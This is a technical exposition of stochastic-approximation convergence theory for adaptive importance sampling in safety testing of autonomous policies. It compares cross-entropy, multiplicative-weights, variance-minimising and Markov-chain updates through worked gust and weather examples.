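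Time in the equation is the sum of the step sizes so far, which *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (2026) calls the ODE (ordinary differential equation) clock. With a_n = 1/n, this clock reaches about 7.5 after 1,000 tests and 14.4 after a million. One unit of clock time takes about 17 tests starting from test 10, and about 1,700 starting from test 1,000. For the same drift, θ moves equally far in both cases. But if the noise in each test has a standard deviation of 1, the combined noise over the unit has a standard deviation of about 0.26 starting from test 10 and 0.025 starting from test 1,000. θ therefore follows the equation more closely as testing continues. *A unified stochastic approximation framework for learning in games* (Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher, 2022) gives conditions under which the gap between θ and the equation's solution shrinks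 to zero over any fixed stretch of clock time.

θ can therefore settle only at the *rest points* of the equation, where h(θ) = 0. A rest point is stable if solutions that start near it return to it. Suppose the landing policy switches to a safer emergency mode in very strong gusts, so that as the gust strength x increases, f(x) rises above 10% and then falls below it again. Both crossings are rest points of dx/dt = 0.1 − f(x), but only the first is stable. Just above the second crossing, the policy fails less than 10% of the time, so the rule raises the gust strength further from the crossing. Noise would eventually push the tests off this point even if they started exactly on it.

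A rule can have several stable rest points, in which case chance and the starting point determine which one the process reaches. According to a result in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025), the process converges to a stable rest point with positive probability if it can still get near that point at every stage, and with certainty if every solution of the equation leads there. Some equations also have solutions that circle forever, but none of those below do. All these results require conditions on the step sizes and the noise, which the next section covers.

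### The cross-entropy update

The simplest cross-entropy update uses one test at a time and leaves out the usual division by the total weight:

m_{n+1} = m_n + a_n w c (T(x) − m_n)

The tester draws a scenario x from the current proposal Q and runs the policy. The marker c is 1 if the policy fails and 0 otherwise, and w is the importance weight P(x)/Q(x). T(x) is a summary of the scenario, and m is the proposal's average of T. For gusts, T(x) is the gust's strength and m is the proposal's mean. For the invented driver's weather, T(x) is a list with a 1 for the weather that occurred and a 0 for each of the other two, so m lists the proposal's three probabilities.

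A safe run changes nothing, while a failure moves m towards the summary of the scenario that caused it. The drift is the average of w c (T(x) − m) over the proposal:

Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x) × (T(x) − m)

= Σ P(x) f(x) T(x) − m Σ P(x) f(x)

= p(m* − m)

The second sum on the middle line is p. The first is p times m*, where m* is the average of T among failures in ordinary use, because a fraction P(x)f(x)/p of those failures occurs in scenario x. The proposal changes from test to test, but it cancels out of the drift and affects only the noise. The only rest point is m*, and it is stable.

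Suppose the proposal for the invented driver gives each kind of weather one third of the tests. Glare then produces five times as many failures as rain, but each rain failure has weight 0.03 and each glare failure only 0.003. The rain failures therefore have twice the total weight of the glare failures, and m moves towards (0, 0.667, 0.333), the failure-conditional distribution. For the landing policy that fails at gusts of 4 or more, m* is 4.23, the mean that the proposal reached after three rounds in the earlier example.

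The factor p in the drift makes this version converge extremely slowly. The distance from m to m* shrinks as e^(−pt), and with a_n = 1/n the clock time t grows only logarithmically with the number of tests. With the driver's failure probability of 0.0015, 98% of the distance would remain after a million tests. The steps have to be roughly 1/p times larger to compensate, but the tester doesn't know p and is running the tests to estimate it.

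The full cross-entropy method avoids this by dividing by the total weight of the runs it refits to. This cancels the factor p, so the drift becomes approximately m* − m. The result is approximate because the ratio of two noisy averages is slightly biased in small batches.

The importance weight also determines what the method converges to. Joseph and Bhatnagar look for the maximum of a function rather than estimate a probability, so they leave out the nominal distribution. While the proposal stays fixed, their running average has a drift of the same form and converges to a weighted average of the top-scoring runs. But as the proposal moves towards this average, the top-scoring runs change, and so does the target. They prove that for a certain class of functions the proposal eventually concentrates on the single best point. In a safety test, that point would be the scenario with the worst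 score, however rarely it occurs in ordinary use.

Even with the weights, m* need not be a useful place to test. Suppose the landing policy fails at gusts of 4 or more from either side. The average failing gust is then 0, so the only rest point is the nominal distribution, where the tests began. In practice the tester would probably not see the proposal settle there. A proposal that had moved to 4.23 on the right would draw a failing gust from the left about once in 10¹⁶ tests. The drift includes these failures at their enormous weight, but no real set of tests would contain them, so the differential equation is a poor guide to how the proposal moves.

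### Multiplicative weights and the replicator equation

In multiplicative reweighting, let q_b be the probability that the tester draws class b. When each test covers one class, the loss estimate L̂_b is the observed loss divided by q_b if the tester drew class b, and 0 otherwise. On average, L̂_b equals the class's true average loss L_b, because dividing by q_b cancels the probability of drawing class b.

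For a small step size a, e^(aL̂) is close to 1 + aL̂, which simplifies the update:

new q_b = q_b e^(aL̂_b) / Σ_j q_j e^(aL̂_j)

≈ q_b(1 + aL̂_b) / (1 + a Σ_j q_j L̂_j)

≈ q_b + a q_b(L̂_b − Σ_j q_j L̂_j)

Averaging over the noise replaces each estimate with the true loss and gives the differential equation

dq_b/dt = q_b(L_b − L̄)

where L̄ = Σ_j q_j L_j is the average loss over all the tests. This is the *replicator equation*, which Taylor and Jonker introduced as a model of evolution. There, L_b is the fitness of a type of organism, and types with above-average fitness take up a growing share of the population. In testing, the classes with above-average loss take up a growing share of the tests.

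When the classes have different losses, the equation has a rest point wherever all the tests go to a single class. The invented driver therefore has three rest points, at normal driving, rain and glare, but only the one at glare is stable. If nearly all the tests were in rain, a small share of glare would grow at a rate of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per unit of clock time. The limit is therefore (0, 0, 1). The nominal distribution can affect this limit only by giving a class a starting share of zero, which then stays at zero.

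When the losses are known and fixed, the equation's exact solution has q_b proportional to its starting value times e^(L_b t). The earlier table for multiplicative reweighting, which uses a = 1 and the true losses, lists this solution at times 0, 10, 20 and 30.

Estimated losses need much smaller steps. Glare starts with a share of 0.001, so a single failure there gives a loss estimate of 1,000. With a = 1, the rule would multiply the weight of glare by e¹⁰⁰⁰. A step size of about 0.0001 would limit the increase to 10%. Mertikopoulos and colleagues describe a standard alternative, EXP3, which spreads a small share of the draws evenly over all classes. This keeps any class from becoming so rare that a single result there outweighs the rest.

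Large steps can also prevent convergence even when there is no noise. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) studies games in which a choice becomes less attractive as more players make it. The replicator equation always converges in these games, but multiplicative weights with large steps almost inevitably become chaotic. This chaos cannot occur with a fixed policy and known losses, because the tests do not change the chances of failure. It could occur if developers kept training the policy on the failures the tests found.

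### Adding a penalty

The version with a penalty for leaving the nominal distribution is easier to follow with a score for each class, z_b = ln(q_b/P_b), where P_b is the nominal probability of class b. The score is zero when the class has its nominal share and rises as the tests concentrate on it. Taking logarithms of the penalised update gives

new z_b = z_b + a(L̂_b − τz_b)

apart from a constant that is the same for every class and disappears when the shares are rescaled to add up to one. The differential equation is dz_b/dt = L_b − τz_b. Without the penalty, scores build up for ever. With it, each score gradually loses what it has accumulated, an effect that *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) calls exponential forgetting in its version of the replicator equation.

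Gains and losses balance at z_b = L_b/τ, so q_b is proportional to P_b e^(L_b/τ), the formula given earlier for the best penalised weights. With τ = 0.1, the scores for normal driving, rain and glare settle at 0, 1 and 5, and the shares at (0.849, 0.023, 0.127). This rest point is stable from any start that gives every class some weight.

### Gradient descent on the variance

A tester can also choose the proposal by directly minimising the variance of the estimate of p. The slope of the variance is zero at the minimum, so this is another root-finding problem. *Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling* (Aolaritei, Van Parys and colleagues, 2025) lists variance minimisation alongside the cross-entropy method as a general way to set a proposal.

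Arouna (2004), in *Adaptative Monte Carlo Method, A Variance Reduction Technique*, applied the idea to problems in finance and reliability. The method shifts the distribution that generates the random inputs, and adjusts the shift while the simulation runs. In the gust example, the proposal is a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1. The variance of one weighted score is v(θ) − p², where v(θ) is the average of w²c over the proposal. Its slope is

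v′(θ) = −(average of w² c (x − θ) over the proposal)

so a step down the slope, with x drawn from the current proposal, is

θ_{n+1} = θ_n + a_n w² c (x − θ_n)

This update differs from the cross-entropy update only in squaring the weight. Gusts just above 4 have larger weights than stronger ones, so squaring increases their influence and the mean settles slightly lower, at 4.12 instead of 4.23. The gain is tiny, since estimating p with a 10% error takes about 447 tests from the new proposal and 450 from the old one.

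The squared weight also makes the update unstable. The weight is w = e^(θ²/2 − θx), so for a gust of 4, w² is about one in nine million when θ = 4 but exactly 1 when θ = 8. If the step size is large enough to make progress at θ = 4, a single failure at θ = 8 can throw θ far out of range, where the weights may be larger still. Arouna addresses this by confining the shift, and proves in a companion paper, *Robbins–Monro algorithms and variance reduction in finance*, that a truncated version of the procedure converges to the best shift for a large class of problems.

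Lemaire and Pagès (2010), in *Unconstrained recursive importance sampling*, remove the need for truncation by rewriting the slope. For the gusts, a change of variable gives

v′(θ) = e^(θ²) × (average of c(y − θ) × (2θ − y) over nominal gusts y)

where c(y − θ) is 1 if the policy fails in a gust of strength y − θ. The factor that grows out of control now stands outside the average. It is always positive, so the procedure can drop it without moving the root.

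This works less well for rare failures, because the tester runs the policy on the gust y − θ, which shifts the tests away from the failures. At θ = 4.12, a failure requires a nominal gust of at least 8.12, which occurs about once in 4 × 10¹⁵ draws. Lemaire and Pagès tried the method on option prices, where nonzero results are usually much more common. A safety tester would do better to keep drawing from the shifted proposal and limit the size of the steps.

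For the invented driver's weather, the limit is the least-variance proposal from earlier, proportional to P(x)√f(x), which is (0, 0.817, 0.183).

### Where each update ends up

All four updates shift tests towards failures but lead to different proposals. In the table below, *relative entropy* means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the last column gives the number of weighted tests needed to estimate p with a 10% error.

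| Target of the update | Limit proportional to | Normal driving | Rain | Glare | Tests that fail | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-conditional distribution (cross-entropy) | P(x)f(x) | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 23% | 630 |
| Least variance | P(x)√f(x) | 0 | 0.817 | 0.183 | 17% | 565 |
| Highest loss (reweighting without a penalty) | Only the class with the highest f(x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | No number is enough |
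| High loss with a relative-entropy penalty, τ = 0.1 | P(x)e^(f(x)/τ) | 0.849 | 0.023 | 0.127 | 7% | 19,100 |

The proposal that produces the most failures is the only one that cannot estimate p. Once every test takes place in glare, the weighted estimate converges to 0.0005, which is the contribution of glare alone, and more tests would make this wrong estimate look more precise.

The penalised proposal fails less often than the first two and needs about 30 times as many tests, because 85% of them still cover normal driving. It may nevertheless suit a tester who isn't sure that normal driving is safe, because the first two proposals end up with no tests there, which is right only if normal driving has zero chance of failure.

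The limits also respond differently to a change in the nominal distribution. Suppose the same policy moves to a city where it rains on 10% of drives instead of 1%, and the share of normal driving falls by the same amount. The failure-conditional proposal now puts 95% of its tests in rain. Unpenalised reweighting still puts all of its tests in glare, so its final test log would look the same in both cities, although the failure probability has risen from 0.0015 to 0.0105.

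## The conditions for convergence and what breaks without them

The limits in the last table come from the drift alone. Whether a real series of tests reaches them also depends on the step sizes a_n, the noise in each update and the starting point. The standard theorems guarantee convergence if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the noise is well behaved, θ stays bounded, the drift leads from the starting point to a stable rest point, and the tests keep returning to every scenario class. A rule that breaks one of these conditions may still converge, but the theorems no longer guarantee it.

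The estimate of p can be unbiased from the first test, whether or not the proposals converge. This requires that every proposal can reach every failure and that the tester weights each result by the proposal that produced it. Poor convergence makes the estimate less precise, sometimes so much that it is useless in practice.

### Step sizes

The first condition is that the steps add up to infinity:

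Σ a_n = ∞

The sum of the steps is the total time over which the updates follow the differential equation. If it is finite, θ may stop before reaching the rest point. For example, the normalised cross-entropy update for the landing policy that fails at gusts of 4 or more has drift m* − m with m* = 4.23, and the proposal's mean m starts at 0. With steps of 1/(n + 1)², the share of the initial distance that remains is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which tends to one half. Even without noise, the mean would stop at 2.11. The tester would see the proposal settle and could easily mistake this for convergence.

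The second condition is that the squares of the steps have a finite sum:

Σ a_n² < ∞

Each update adds a_n times the noise. If the noise has variance σ², the total variance it adds after test n is σ² times the sum of the squares of the remaining steps. If the sum of the squares of all the steps is finite, this remainder shrinks to zero as n grows. With a constant step, the effect of the noise never dies away. For example, if the drift is m* − m, the step is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, m keeps fluctuating around m* with a standard deviation of 0.23.

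Steps of the form n^(−α) meet the first condition when α is at most 1 and the second when α is above 1/2, so every α above 1/2 and up to 1 meets both. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (Huang, 2025) compares the powers 1/2, 1 and 1.1 and concludes that only 1/n meets both conditions. This is wrong because the comparison skips the powers between 1/2 and 1. For example, the squares of the steps n^(−0.7) add up to about 3.1, while the steps themselves add up to 208 after a million tests, compared with 14.4 for 1/n.

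Steps of 1/√n just miss the second condition, but m can still converge. With the drift m* − m, the variance of m around m* is roughly a_nσ²/2, which shrinks to zero. The condition matters more when the tester knows only that the noise has bounded variance, because occasional very large errors are then possible. Importance weights can produce such noise.

### Steps that shrink too fast for a rare failure

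Step sizes can satisfy both conditions and still make convergence too slow to be useful. The simplest cross-entropy update in the previous section has the drift p(m* − m). With a_n = 1/n, test n multiplies the expected distance to m* by 1 − p/n, so after n tests that distance has shrunk roughly in proportion to n^(−p). For the invented driver, p is 0.0015, and halving the initial error takes about 2^(1/0.0015) tests, or about 2^667, a number with 201 digits.

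Larger steps help. With a_n = c/n, the initial error shrinks like n^(−cp), while the error due to noise shrinks at best like 1/√n. To get this usual rate overall, cp has to exceed 1/2, so c has to exceed 333. In *Simulation Optimization and Stochastic Gradients*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2025) derive a general error bound with the same feature and use it to explain why steps of this form can perform poorly even though they achieve the best possible rate in the long run.

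For large n, the variance of m is proportional to c²/(2cp − 1), which is smallest at c = 1/p, or 667. The choice doesn't have to be exact, since 400 and 2,000 both give 1.8 times the smallest variance. But a tester who doesn't know p to within a factor of two or three can't be sure of choosing a c in that range. Aolaritei and colleagues describe the same difficulty for optimisation in general. The best version of the Robbins–Monro rule depends on how the drift changes near the solution, so the user would have to know the solution in advance.

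A large c also makes the first steps too big. Suppose the driver's proposal gives each kind of weather one third of the tests, so that a rain failure has weight 0.03. If c = 667 and the first test is a rain failure, the update moves m by 20 times its distance from rain, which makes the other probabilities negative. Steps of 667/(n + 20) avoid this for the starting proposal and are close to 667/n when n is large.

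### Averaging the iterates

Polyak and Ruppert found a way to get the best long-run precision without knowing the best c. The tester uses steps that shrink more slowly than 1/n, such as n^(−0.7), and reports the average of all the values of θ so far instead of the latest one. The larger steps bring θ close to the rest point sooner but make it fluctuate more around that point. Averaging largely cancels these fluctuations.

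When the drift is m* − m and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the latest value of m after 10,000 tests has a standard deviation of about 0.028. The average of all the values has a standard deviation of about 0.010, which is as good as the best choice of c would give. The tester can use this average as the final proposal.

Averaging does not solve the problem of a very small p. With the drift p(m* − m) and steps of n^(−0.7), halving the driver's initial error takes about 14 million tests, which is far fewer than 2^667 but far more than the 66,600 that random testing needs to estimate p itself with a 10% error. Meanwhile, early values far from m* also pull the average away from it. The tester still has to multiply the steps by something close to 1/p or divide the update by an estimate of p.

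### Noise that averages zero

Errors that average zero cancel over many tests, but a systematic error changes the drift and moves the rest point. If a rule has drift m* − m and its average update is off by a constant b, it converges to m* + b instead of m*, and running more tests doesn't remove the error.

Some useful measurements always have a systematic error. Suppose a tester wants to find the gust strength at which the landing policy fails most often. The rule then has to follow the slope of f(x), but a test shows only whether the policy failed. The tester can run the policy at x + d and x − d, subtract the second result from the first and divide by 2d. This approximates the slope with a systematic error that shrinks as d gets smaller, but the noise grows like 1/d.

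Fu and colleagues describe the usual compromise, which goes back to Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1952. The distance d_n shrinks to zero over the tests, and the steps a_n shrink fast enough for Σ(a_n/d_n)² to be finite. The error's best convergence rate then falls from n^(−1/2) to n^(−1/3), so reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many tests instead of 100 times.

### Noise with bounded variance

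Importance weights can make the noise enormous. In the gust example, where the failure probability is about 32 in a million, the average square of a weighted score depends on the mean of the proposal as follows:

| Mean of the proposal | Average squared score |
|---|---|
| 0 (random testing) | 0.000032 |
| 4 | 0.0000000055 |
| 8 | 0.000011 |
| 12 | 220,000 |

A proposal centred on 12 almost never produces a gust just above 4, but such a gust would have a weight of about 26 billion. The variance is finite for every mean, but no single upper bound holds for all means, and the standard theorems require one. The tester would probably not notice the problem, because gusts with such large weights hardly ever occur in the tests.

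Bounding the weights solves this. If 5% of the draws come from the nominal distribution, no weight exceeds 20, and the average squared score cannot exceed 20p, or 0.00063, whatever the mean is. Bounding the weights also helps prevent underestimates of p.

For a list of scenario classes, a minimum share for each class, like the one in EXP3, has the same effect.

### Why a small batch shifts the limit

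The full cross-entropy method divides by the total weight of the batch. This introduces a systematic error, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages.

The error is easiest to see if every batch contains exactly one failure. The method multiplies the summary of that failure by its weight and then divides by the same weight. The weight cancels, so the proposal moves towards the failed class as if there were no weights at all. If q_b is the share of tests in class b, f_b its chance of failure and f̄ the average chance of failure over all the tests, the drift is proportional to

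q_b(f_b − f̄)

This is the replicator equation again. The proposal for the invented driver now puts every test in glare, instead of converging to two thirds rain and one third glare. The weighted estimate then misses the two thirds of the failure probability that comes from rain.

Larger batches reduce the error. At the correct proposal, a rain failure weighs five times as much as a glare failure. A batch with unusually many rain failures therefore has an unusually large total weight, and dividing by that total limits their influence. When a batch has few rain failures, the total is small, so dividing by it exaggerates the influence of glare. With ten failures in every batch, the rain share settles at about 60% instead of 67%. With four or fewer, it falls to zero.

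Jiaqiao Hu (2012) discusses this ratio bias in a closely related search method. If each round uses only its own runs, the batches have to keep growing, at least as fast as some power of the round number. Hu's alternative is to keep two running averages, one for the numerator and one for the denominator, and to divide only afterwards. For the cross-entropy update these are

S_{n+1} = S_n + b_n(w c T(x) − S_n)

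R_{n+1} = R_n + b_n(w c − R_n)

where b_n is a second step size and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. S converges to pm* and R to p, so their ratio converges to m*. The proposal then moves towards S/R with its own steps. Earlier results stay in the averages, so a small batch of constant size is enough. Joseph and Bhatnagar also use running averages in place of separate batches, which saves both computation and storage.

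### Keeping the iterates bounded

The differential equation describes where θ goes only if θ stays bounded. Class probabilities stay between 0 and 1 as long as no update overshoots its target, but the mean of a gust distribution has no built-in limits.

One remedy is *projection*, in which the tester moves θ back to the nearest permitted value whenever an update takes it out of range. O'Kelly and colleagues restricted their 404 network values in a similar way. Aolaritei and colleagues assume a bounded range for the proposal's settings. They note that this makes their procedure simpler than an earlier one for unbounded settings, which needed an extra importance-sampling step.

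Projection keeps θ bounded, but it can also create a limit where the drift is not zero. In the earlier example, the landing policy has an emergency mode that brings its chance of failure back below 10% in very strong gusts. If the tester starts above the strength where this happens, the rule keeps raising the gust strength. With a cap at 15, the tests settle at 15, although the policy fails less than 10% of the time there. A tester whose rule settles at the edge of the permitted range should widen the range or start somewhere else before drawing conclusions from the result.

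The *Borkar–Meyn test* can sometimes show that θ stays bounded without projection. To find how the drift behaves when θ is far from zero, the tester replaces h(θ) by h(sθ)/s and lets s grow to infinity. θ stays bounded if every solution of the differential equation with this limiting drift converges to zero, the steps meet the two conditions above, the drift does not change too abruptly, and the variance of the noise grows no faster than the square of θ's distance from zero.

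For the drift p(m* − m), the constant pm* disappears in the limit, leaving −pm, which drives m to zero as the test requires. With an unrestricted gust proposal, the noise fails the test because its variance eventually grows roughly like e^(m²/2), much faster than m². The update passes if a fixed share of the draws comes from the nominal distribution, because this bounds the weights.

The test can also be inconclusive. In Robbins and Monro's rule for finding the gust strength with a 10% chance of failure, the drift is never larger than 0.9 in either direction, so dividing it by s gives zero as s grows. The solution of an equation with zero drift stays where it starts. Yet Robbins and Monro proved that their rule converges if the chance of failure rises with gust strength.

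### A rest point the tests can reach

Bounded iterates do not necessarily converge. Fu and colleagues warn that without further assumptions about the drift, the differential-equation method shows only that θ approaches an *invariant set*, a set of points that solutions of the equation never leave. This set may be a closed loop or contain points where the drift is not zero. For θ to converge to a particular limit, the drift must have a stable rest point, and θ must start in, or keep returning to, the region from which solutions lead to that point.

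The cross-entropy drift p(m* − m) meets this condition from any starting point, because every starting point leads to m*. The replicator equation meets it only if the most dangerous class starts with a positive share. A landing policy with two separate ranges of dangerous gusts would have two stable crossings of the 10% line, and the tester would have to start from several gust strengths to find both.

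The method also requires a continuous drift, which a safety test may not have. Suppose the landing policy never fails in gusts below 4 and always fails from 4 upwards. No gust strength then gives a 10% chance of failure, so the drift 0.1 − f(x) has no root. The rule still converges to 4, because it raises every gust below 4 and lowers the rest. Fu and colleagues contrast the differential-equation method with an older, statistical type of proof, which usually doesn't require a smooth drift but does require some knowledge of the limit beforehand.

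### Repeated visits to every class

A tester learns about a scenario class only by testing it. If the tester abandons a class after a few unlucky results, no later result can correct the mistake, so convergence requires continuing to test every class. Fu and colleagues give the same condition for Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action in each situation. Q-learning converges only if the program tries every action in every situation infinitely often.

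Cross-entropy updates can easily break this condition. Suppose the tester runs one scenario per round and then moves 10% of the probability to the class of the top-scoring run. With only one run, that is always the class just tested. A class that starts with a share of 0.001 and goes untested has a share of 0.0009 after one round, 0.00081 after two, and so on. The shares add up to

0.001 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.01

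so the chance that the class is ever tested is about 1%. In the invented driver, this class is glare, which causes a third of all failures.

Wu and Kolonko (2014), in *Asymptotic Properties of a Generalized Cross Entropy Optimization Algorithm*, give a general criterion. For a single list of classes, it depends on the sum

Σ (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2)…(1 − a_n)

Each product is the fraction of its starting share that an untested class has left after n updates. If the sum is infinite, the rule is certain to test every class eventually. If it is finite, the rule may miss a class forever. Applying this to a class with a starting share of 0.001 gives:

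| Step after test n | Meets both step-size conditions | Chance of never testing the class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 99.0% |
| 0.01 | No | 90.5% |
| (n + 1)^(−0.7) | Yes | 99.8% |
| 0.1 × n^(−0.7) | Yes | 63% |
| 1/(n + 1) | Yes | 0 |

The steps in the third row meet both step-size conditions but do worse than a constant step of 0.1, because the first few updates are so large. Making them ten times smaller helps, but the tests can still permanently stop covering the rare class. The step-size conditions alone therefore do not ensure that a rare class keeps being tested.

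Steps of 1/(n + 1) pass the criterion, since the products are 1/(n + 1) and their sum is infinite. But the sum grows so slowly that it takes about 10³⁰¹ tests to have even a 50% chance of testing the class.

Larger batches are a more practical remedy. With a constant step of 0.1, increasing the batch size to 100 runs per round reduces the chance of missing the class forever from 99% to 37%. With 1,000 runs, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. This agrees with Wu and Kolonko's result that, with constant steps, some chance of missing the best solution always remains, but it tends to zero as the batches grow or the steps shrink.

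The most reliable solution is a probability floor. If 10% of all tests come from the nominal distribution, the class always makes up at least 0.01% of tests. The tester then has a 95% chance of seeing it within about 30,000 tests, whatever the update does. Spreading the same 10% evenly over the three kinds of weather raises the minimum share to 3.3% and reduces the number of tests needed to about 90. An even spread requires a manageable list of classes.

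The condition is stricter when scenarios have many separate features. Suppose the proposal chooses and updates the weather, the road type and the traffic independently. The probability of a particular combination is the product of three probabilities, so it falls much faster when the combination goes untested. For L features, Wu and Kolonko's guarantee requires the sum to remain infinite after each of its terms is raised to the power L. Steps of 1/(L(n + 1)) meet this requirement, but steps of 1/(n + 1) no longer do. The wait is again far too long to be practical, and a floor on the probabilities within each feature still leaves rare combinations with a tiny probability.

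### What researchers have proved about the cross-entropy method

Most convergence theorems for the cross-entropy method concern optimisation, which here means finding the scenario with the worst score, rather than estimating p. *Convergence properties of the cross-entropy method for discrete optimization* (Costa, Jones and Kroese, 2007) shows that a popular version converges and finds an optimal solution with a probability that can be made arbitrarily close to 1. It also gives conditions under which the method is certain to generate an optimal solution eventually.

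In the popular version, each solution is a string of yes-or-no choices and the step size is constant. The optimum counts as found if it is tested at least once, even if the proposals converge to something else. *Online Variants of the Cross-Entropy Method* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) restates the theorem and extends it to versions that update after every test. Szita and Lőrincz call the theorem's statements rather weak and describe the process as a "trapped random walk", in which the probabilities move up and down until each one converges to 0 or 1 and can no longer change. Smaller steps make the walk last longer, which allows more time to find the best solution.

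Under the one-run-per-round rule from the previous example, the scores have no influence on which class the tests get trapped in. Each class gains probability when the tester draws it and loses some when the tester draws another, and on average its share stays the same. The chance that a class eventually gets all the tests therefore equals its starting share. For the invented driver, there is a 98.9% chance that all the tests end up in normal driving. Larger batches let the method compare runs, which gives dangerous classes an advantage, but the tests can still get trapped.

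Wu and Kolonko proved a stronger result about constant steps. After a finite number of rounds, every later batch contains only copies of one solution, which need not be the best one. They suggest that this may explain why other researchers saw the method stagnate on a graph-cutting problem. A tester would then use the rest of the budget repeating one scenario, though the log would still contain any failures from earlier rounds.

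Large batches can compensate for a constant step on some problems. Wu and Kolonko analysed a test problem in which the score is the number of consecutive ones at the start of a string of L zeros and ones. With a constant step and batches that grow slightly faster than L², the method finds the best string within L rounds with a probability that approaches 1 as L grows. The score guides the search because it increases with each correct choice in turn. The search has no such guidance when a failure needs several conditions at once and there is no sign of danger until all of them are present.

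Wu and Kolonko also showed that the proposals can converge while the method remains certain to find an optimum, a question that Costa, Jones and Kroese had left open. Their schedule takes occasional large steps, separated by longer and longer stretches of tiny ones. For a single list of classes, the large steps could come in rounds 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Each large step reduces the share of an untested class, but the next stretch is long enough to make up for the reduction. The large steps never shrink, so the sum of their squares is infinite and the schedule breaks the classical condition. Wu and Kolonko could not show that the proposals converge to an optimal solution.

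*On the performance of the cross entropy method* connected the method to stochastic approximation and used that connection to study whether it converges and how fast. Hu, Hu and Chang (2012), in *A Stochastic Approximation Framework for a Class of Randomized Optimization Algorithms*, extended the approach to a wider class of methods that sample from a distribution and update it. Their framework can be used to analyse convergence and long-run convergence rates systematically, and their preliminary experiments suggest that versions designed with it may work better than existing ones. Ping Hu's 2012 thesis applies such a framework to a modified version of the cross-entropy method, so its results do not necessarily apply to the version in a standard software package.

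The running averages S and R come from this work. Jiaqiao Hu presents a theorem for a related method. The method gives each run a weight that rises exponentially with its score, then divides that weight by the run's probability under the proposal, so a rarely drawn scenario counts for more when it appears. For the theorem to hold, the step sizes of the proposal and the step sizes b_n of the running averages must each have an infinite sum, and the squares of the b_n must have a finite sum. The emphasis on high scores must also increase gradually. Under these and some further assumptions, including a single best solution, the proposals converge to that solution with probability 1, even with small batches of constant size.

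*Cross-Entropy method* (2006) uses simple counterexamples to show that the classical method can also have trouble converging when the score of a solution varies from run to run, as it does when a policy's outcomes are random. Suppose one traffic scenario always leaves a gap of 2 metres between two cars, while in another the gap averages 5 metres with a standard deviation of 2. If the tester runs both equally often and keeps the most dangerous 1% of runs, all of them will come from the second scenario. This is the right choice if the tester is looking for collisions, because about 0.6% of runs in the second scenario end in a crash and none do in the first, but the wrong one if the goal is to find the smallest average gap. The weighted pass-or-fail update avoids the ambiguity because its drift depends on each scenario's chance of failure f(x), not on its best or worst single run.

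## A method with a convergence proof: changing the environment step by step

The theorems on the cross-entropy method mostly concern the search for a worst scenario. *Adaptive Importance Sampling Technique for Markov Chains Using Stochastic Approximation* (Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja, 2006) proves convergence for a method that estimates the failure probability. The method changes the probabilities of what happens next at every step of a run, rather than choosing a whole scenario at the start, and it revises those probabilities after every step.

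The method applies to a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. In a driving test, a state might record the positions and speeds of all the cars. The policy is fixed, so the probabilities of moving from one state to the next include its reactions. A run ends when it reaches a failure or a safe ending, such as the car clearing a junction.

### The ideal chances at each step

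Let P(s→s′) be the nominal probability of moving from state s to state s′. The *value* J\*(s) is the chance that a run now in state s will end in failure, so the value of the starting state is the failure probability p. Let c be 1 if s′ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and set the value of every end state to zero, so that c alone counts the failure. Then:

J\*(s) = Σ P(s→s′) × [c + J\*(s′)]

The ideal probability of drawing the move from s to s′ is

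Q\*(s→s′) = P(s→s′) × [c + J\*(s′)] / J\*(s)

This is the chance of moving to s′ given that the run will end in failure. Drawing every step this way gives the zero-variance distribution. In the example of the invented driver, the tester could choose only the weather and so could not reach this distribution. Here the tester controls the randomness at every step and can reach it, but only by knowing in advance the chance of failure from every state.

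### The two updates

Ahamed and colleagues learn these values during the tests. They keep a guess J(s) for every state and a table of sampling probabilities Q(s→s′). The guesses start at any positive numbers, and Q can start equal to P. After each move from s to s′, the tester makes two updates:

1. new J(s) = (1 − a) × J(s) + a × [c + J(s′)] × P(s→s′)/Q(s→s′)
2. new entry for s→s′ = the larger of P(s→s′) × [c + J(s′)]/J(s) and δ

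The second update uses the new J(s). The tester then rescales the probabilities of all moves out of s so they add up to one.

The floor δ is a positive number well below the smallest nominal probability in the chain. It keeps every move possible and limits the weight P/Q. When a run ends, the tester draws the next starting state from a *restart distribution* μ, which must give the runs a chance of visiting every state. The simplest choice is to make all starting states equally likely.

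Suppose a car in a risky state crashes with probability 0.02 and otherwise reaches a safe ending. The guess for this state is 0.1, the step size is 0.1, and Q still equals P. The tester sees a crash. Its weight is 1, so the guess rises to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. The entry for the crash becomes 0.02 × 1/0.19 = 0.105, while the entry for the safe ending stays at 0.98. After rescaling, the sampled chance of a crash is 0.105/1.085, or about 9.7%, nearly five times the nominal 2%.

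The true value is 0.02, so the guess has moved the wrong way, but later results correct it. If the next run from this state ends safely, the guess falls to 0.171, and the entry for the safe ending drops to the floor because c and J(s′) are both zero. With δ = 0.001, the following run from this state has a 99% chance of crashing, but a crash now has a weight of only 0.0202, so it lowers the guess towards the true value. Once the guess is right, the entry for the crash is 0.02 × 1/0.02 = 1, and about 99.9% of the runs from this state crash.

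### Why the values converge

The average change in the guess for state s, apart from the step size, is

Σ Q(s→s′) × [P(s→s′)/Q(s→s′)] × [c + J(s′)] − J(s)

= Σ P(s→s′) × [c + J(s′)] − J(s)

The sampling probabilities cancel, as the proposal did in the cross-entropy drift. So the update for state s has the same target no matter how the tester currently draws the steps.

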